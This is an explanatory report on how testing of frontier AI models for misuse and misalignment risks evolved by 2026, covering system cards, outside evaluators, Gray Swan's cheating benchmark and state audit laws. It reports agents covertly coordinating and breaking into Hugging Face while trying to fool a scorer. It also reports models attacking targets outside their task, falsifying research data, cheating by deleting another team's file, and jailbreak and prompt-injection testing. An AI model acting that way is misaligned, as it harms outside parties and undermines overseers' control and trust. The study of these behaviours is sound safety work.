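In earlier studies of fairness testing, many practitioners had never tested a model for bias. Those who had often did so because one employee cared about it or the press had reported a problem. From 2023 onwards, more practitioners described regular procedures and dedicated staff. Regulation is one likely reason, along with better tools, public attention and companies' own policies. If red teaming follows the same course, compliance may lead companies to replace occasional exercises with permanent teams.

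But the review also contains good examples of decoupling. A few studies looked at fairness testing in finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied. Companies there often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned it to anyone with the right expertise. Deng and colleagues warn that new rules could produce more of this "symbolic compliance". They recommend that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, rather than write longer reports.

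Some evidence also suggests that laws direct attention to particular harms. Four surveys asked practitioners to rank responsible AI values, and privacy came first in all of them. Deng and colleagues connect this with the strong influence of privacy law. European practitioners in particular often said they had learned about responsible AI through the GDPR. Privacy might have ranked highly anyway, since one of the surveys found that the general public cared about it even more than practitioners did. Still, the pattern is consistent with people concentrating on the harms that a law names.

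Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. Only nine included participants from Asia, so the review overlaps little with the interviews in China. Deng and colleagues call for research on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where fast development and high stakes may create different pressures. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they can observe the industry closely, but their employer has an interest in how regulators see it. Most of the evidence also comes from what practitioners told researchers. An employee who says her team got its budget because of a law may well be right, but she may not know what the company cut to pay for it.

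Whether compliance testing displaces other testing depends largely on whether the budget grows to cover it. New money could let a developer keep its biologists, but a red team with the same staff and deadlines would probably have to drop some other testing. Small companies are at greater risk of this, because start-ups in the studies had less time and money for responsible AI than large technology companies with dedicated teams. The e-commerce engineer in China thought market leaders had enough computing power to use some on security, while companies trying to catch up mostly wanted to avoid mistakes and keep their users.

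## Where is testing for catastrophic and misalignment risks done now?

AI developers and a small number of outside evaluators now do most of the testing for catastrophic and misalignment risks. Much of it goes by names other than "red teaming", such as capability evaluation, alignment assessment and audit. Anyone who searched a developer's documents for "red teaming" would miss this work and might conclude that it had shrunk.

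### What OpenAI and Anthropic call red teaming

Both companies publish system cards, long documents about how they tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers its first model to reach what the company calls the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

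OpenAI sorted the main tests of serious risks as follows:

| What the test examines | OpenAI's heading | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether jailbreaks defeat the safeguards against biological and cyber misuse | Red-teaming for Jailbreaks | OpenAI and four private organisations |
| Whether hidden instructions can hijack the model | Robustness | OpenAI and Gray Swan |
| How well the model can hack | Preparedness | OpenAI and Irregular, a security laboratory |
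| Whether the model breaks rules or misreports its work | Alignment | OpenAI |
| Whether it deceives people, sabotages research or attacks targets outside its task | Alignment, as external evaluations | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research |

OpenAI therefore kept the name "red teaming" for work on catastrophic misuse, but only for attacks on the safeguards. One measured part of its automated red teaming used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, or almost 23 years on a single chip. The four private organisations combined automated and human attacks, and could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack.

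OpenAI judged a jailbreak by whether it unlocked forbidden help and how much it weakened the model's abilities, so a jailbreak that produced useless answers counted for less. None of the four organisations found one that met the criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added countermeasures.

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI used "red teaming" to cover three questions: what the model can do, whether an attacker can get it to do that, and how it behaves when nobody is attacking. The Astra headings separate these questions and use "red teaming" only for the one about attackers, a usage closer to the military meaning than OpenAI's in 2023.

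The company still uses the term more loosely in passing. Its software for practising prompt injection attacks is called GPT-Red, and Apollo tested for deception in "red-team environments".

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists tests of biology, hacking and AI self-improvement under "Preparedness Assessment". *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some of the biology tests, which OpenAI calls evaluations. In one, the model had to predict whether experiments would support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, the outside group Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own, using harmless organisms as stand-ins. Neither test requires anyone to play an attacker, so "evaluation" describes them better than "red teaming" does.

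In one of its system cards, Anthropic put "External Red Teaming" under prompt injection in a chapter on AI agents, and gave "Alignment assessment" its own chapter. The red teaming heading in that card covers application security, the kind of risk that corporate buyers ask about most.

Anthropic still uses the term "red team" for work on catastrophic risks. Its Frontier Red Team studies what new models could do in areas such as hacking and biology, much as the company's biosecurity testers did in 2023. Anthropic also used the term in a report on misalignment, which it corrected in April 2026 to clarify that it had red-teamed one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system (Anthropic, 2026). That red-teaming targeted a safeguard against the company's own models.

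The headings in these documents are a poor measure of what companies test. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI's work on self-replication and deception grew into a long chapter on alignment, but a researcher who counted only "red teaming" headings would think it had disappeared.

Expert work on biology has moved in the same way. OpenAI called its outside experts on GPT-4 "red teamers". In 2026 it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders on how future models might help someone develop a new pathogen, and reported this as "threat modelling".

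### Agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, some AI agents acted in a misaligned way during an OpenAI test for catastrophic misuse. They were being run on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking problems, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company which hosts AI models and data online.

OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the benchmark's automated scorer so that they could fool it. The attack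 harmed a real company, unlike GPT-4's lie to a TaskRabbit worker in 2022.

OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing. Astra-based models had to pass alignment tests before wider use as coding agents inside the company, and OpenAI paused work that did not meet the new requirements. It made these changes partly because of the breach and partly because it realised soon afterwards that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's safety policy requires safeguards for such a model even when only employees use it.

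The breach led more directly to new tests. In one, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second target, which a well-behaved model should leave alone, in the surrounding test infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time.

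In another test, agents could use a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples, while Astra sometimes used the board but never followed them.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's perfect score on the planted targets did not show that it would respect every boundary. The company had not built training exercises to match that test, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

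The breach also increased political demand for testing. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, reported that members of Congress wanted urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat. They also reported that Anthropic's agents had reached the internet from a supposedly secure environment and hacked into companies. The White House had meanwhile announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it, so outsiders cannot check which dangers it covers.

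### The outside evaluators

AISI's results show why it matters who runs a test. OpenAI had recorded no attacks by Astra on the planted targets, but when AISI gave the model difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment, it sometimes attacked targets outside its task, including open-source software projects. This happened in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly put it off limits.

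AISI could not tell how far Astra's behaviour depended on recognising that the environment was fake. If the model attacked only when it correctly recognised this, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions. Stokel-Walker had reported in August that agents in a UK evaluation took unauthorised actions online, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

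AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it does not depend on selling tests to the developers, though it does rely on them for access. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests AISI ran with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer could not do. Both models managed to break into a simulated company network that had been through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in.

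METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time to provide more complete records after METR pointed out gaps.

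OpenAI also limited which events METR could investigate by choosing the dates in scope. METR did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to fix the problems. METR reported that, apart from cases it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR still had much better access than ARC had to GPT-4 in 2022.

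Time also limits testing. Apollo had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage, and for two of them it had full-speed access to a version whose reasoning it could read. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo believed the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

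SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had more time to test. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It tested several versions of the model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio controlled the methods.

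GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio's most important finding was that an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests in a benchmark that asks an agent to get a dangerous order past DNA suppliers' checks. Earlier models had refused every such request, even with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off.

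OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the public would probably not have encountered the gap directly. The fix added a second layer of protection in case someone defeated the filters.

This is what a red team is supposed to achieve, although SecureBio calls its work an assessment. SecureBio also checked the new version and published the result, so the public could tell that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

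Testers may fall behind even if they do more testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted from the November system card that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. He considered this losing ground because he expected the challenge to grow and tests to become more misleading as models improved. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

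### A commercial red-teaming firm counts cheating

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, whose customers include companies that deploy AI agents, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how frontier models perform on its safety tests. The tracker contains 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

The firm measures five "general" risks (security, data protection, harmful content, bias and human–AI interaction) and four "catastrophic" ones (chemical risks, biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control). Europe's Code of Practice also uses the terms "harmful manipulation" and "loss of control", so regulation may have influenced what this commercial firm chose to measure.

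Gray Swan counts cheating as a loss-of-control risk. It tests each agent in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

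| Model | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The range across all models is much wider. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

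Like the bank's overall pass rate, the average cheating rate can hide a specific weakness. An agent that cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others would average 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Cheating is also weaker evidence of misalignment than the label "loss of control" suggests. The agent that deleted another team's file disregarded what its users obviously wanted, but it was trying to finish the job they had given it and may not have had any lasting aim of its own. Still, the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have started by looking for a way to cheat on a task, so the habit can lead to serious harm if many capable agents share it.

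Gray Swan uses the term "red teaming" for its public competitions. It has held 19 since September 2024, with more than $1 million in prizes, and uses the winning attacks in its benchmarks. Fortune reported another $300,000 in prizes for a new version of the contest aimed at AI agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The cheating test doesn't need such attacks, because it measures what agents do on ordinary tasks.

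Gray Swan sells protection against some of the attacks it measures and works with AI developers whose models it ranks. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions to test Astra for prompt injection, and Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Gray Swan publishes its methods and a policy on independence, but it keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. Keeping them private also makes the benchmarks harder for others to check.

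### What California, New York and Illinois require

In California, New York and Illinois, compliance demand pushes testing towards catastrophic risk. All three states have passed frontier model laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing the most serious risks.

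California's SB 53 passed in 2025 and inspired the other two laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a group report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's approach. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence so that government bodies can check their claims. The law is meant to reduce risks now and to produce evidence for later rules.

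Illinois went further in 2026. Under SB 315, developers of frontier models must have an independent outsider audit them every year, as the advocacy group Transparency Coalition explains in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. They must also:

- publish a framework on catastrophic risks, covering how they assess and reduce them, cybersecurity and internal governance, and update it every year
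- publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model
- publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk

Other laws passed in 2026 deal with who may audit AI. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones, so it is well informed but not neutral.

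The Transparency Coalition, AEI and Ziosi sum up these duties as audits, assessments and verification, not as red teaming. A developer can still use red teaming to produce the evidence that an auditor examines. California's register also gives testing firms a legal reason to care what their work is called. Depending on how regulators define an AI audit, a firm might register to sell audits, or call its work red teaming and stay off the register.

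An auditor may confirm that a developer followed its published framework without learning whether the framework was any good. A developer that promised three days of outside testing for deception and delivered them would pass, even though Apollo considered three days too short to show much. The standards that California's working groups write could determine whether auditors also assess the quality of the framework.

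The laws therefore make evidence about catastrophic risk more valuable to developers but don't guarantee its quality. Anthropic already openly links this evidence to compliance. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes tests relating to both its "Frontier Compliance Framework" and its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on serious risks.

State lawmakers had begun this work before the Hugging Face breach, but the breach gave supporters of audits a vivid example, which the Transparency Coalition used to open its argument. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do.

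Few people may be able to test for catastrophic and misalignment risks independently. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to be lenient.

### Do corporate customers compete for the same testers?

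A bank that pays for tests of its chatbot could draw people away from work on catastrophic risks, or it could help keep the firms that work on those risks in business.

Competition for testers is most likely in cybersecurity. Irregular's testers examine whether a model can find new flaws in browsers, phones and databases, and people with those skills could also work protecting banks. AI developers and banks both advertise jobs for people who can attack AI systems. Demand overlaps much less in biology. SecureBio had virologists question GPT-6.2 Astra by hand, and few companies would hire a virologist to test a customer chatbot.

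Gray Swan is the clearest example of support in the other direction. Its competitions produce attacks that help protect corporate agents, and AI developers use some of them to test new models. The firm also has a commercial reason to publish its results on chemical and biological misuse, because they attract attention to the business. The methods also overlap at OpenAI, which uses GPT-Red to help test for both prompt injection and jailbreaks of its biological safeguards.

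Corporate customers are also starting to care about misalignment, because an agent that deletes a colleague's files or makes an unauthorised payment costs its owner money, whatever the cause. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Astra caused such unintended outcomes in 3.4% of cases without special instructions, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Business customers can also receive alerts when OpenAI's monitoring detects possible misalignment. A company that buys agents therefore has reason to pay for some of these tests.

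Corporate compliance demand doesn't extend to every risk. A bank would want to know whether an agent makes unauthorised payments, but it has little reason to pay for a test of whether the same model would sabotage safety research at OpenAI. Someone else has to fund that work, so developers, governments and laws such as Illinois's matter most there.

Measuring displacement would require several years of figures on the staff and money that testing firms and developers devote to each kind of risk. OpenAI's 200,000 chip-hours and METR's six days are amounts of work at one point in time, and they don't show whether the total is rising or what the same people would otherwise have done.

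For the evaluators who tested OpenAI's models, the more immediate shortage was time with the models before release. OpenAI could have given Apollo two weeks instead of three days without recruiting anyone from corporate employers such as banks.
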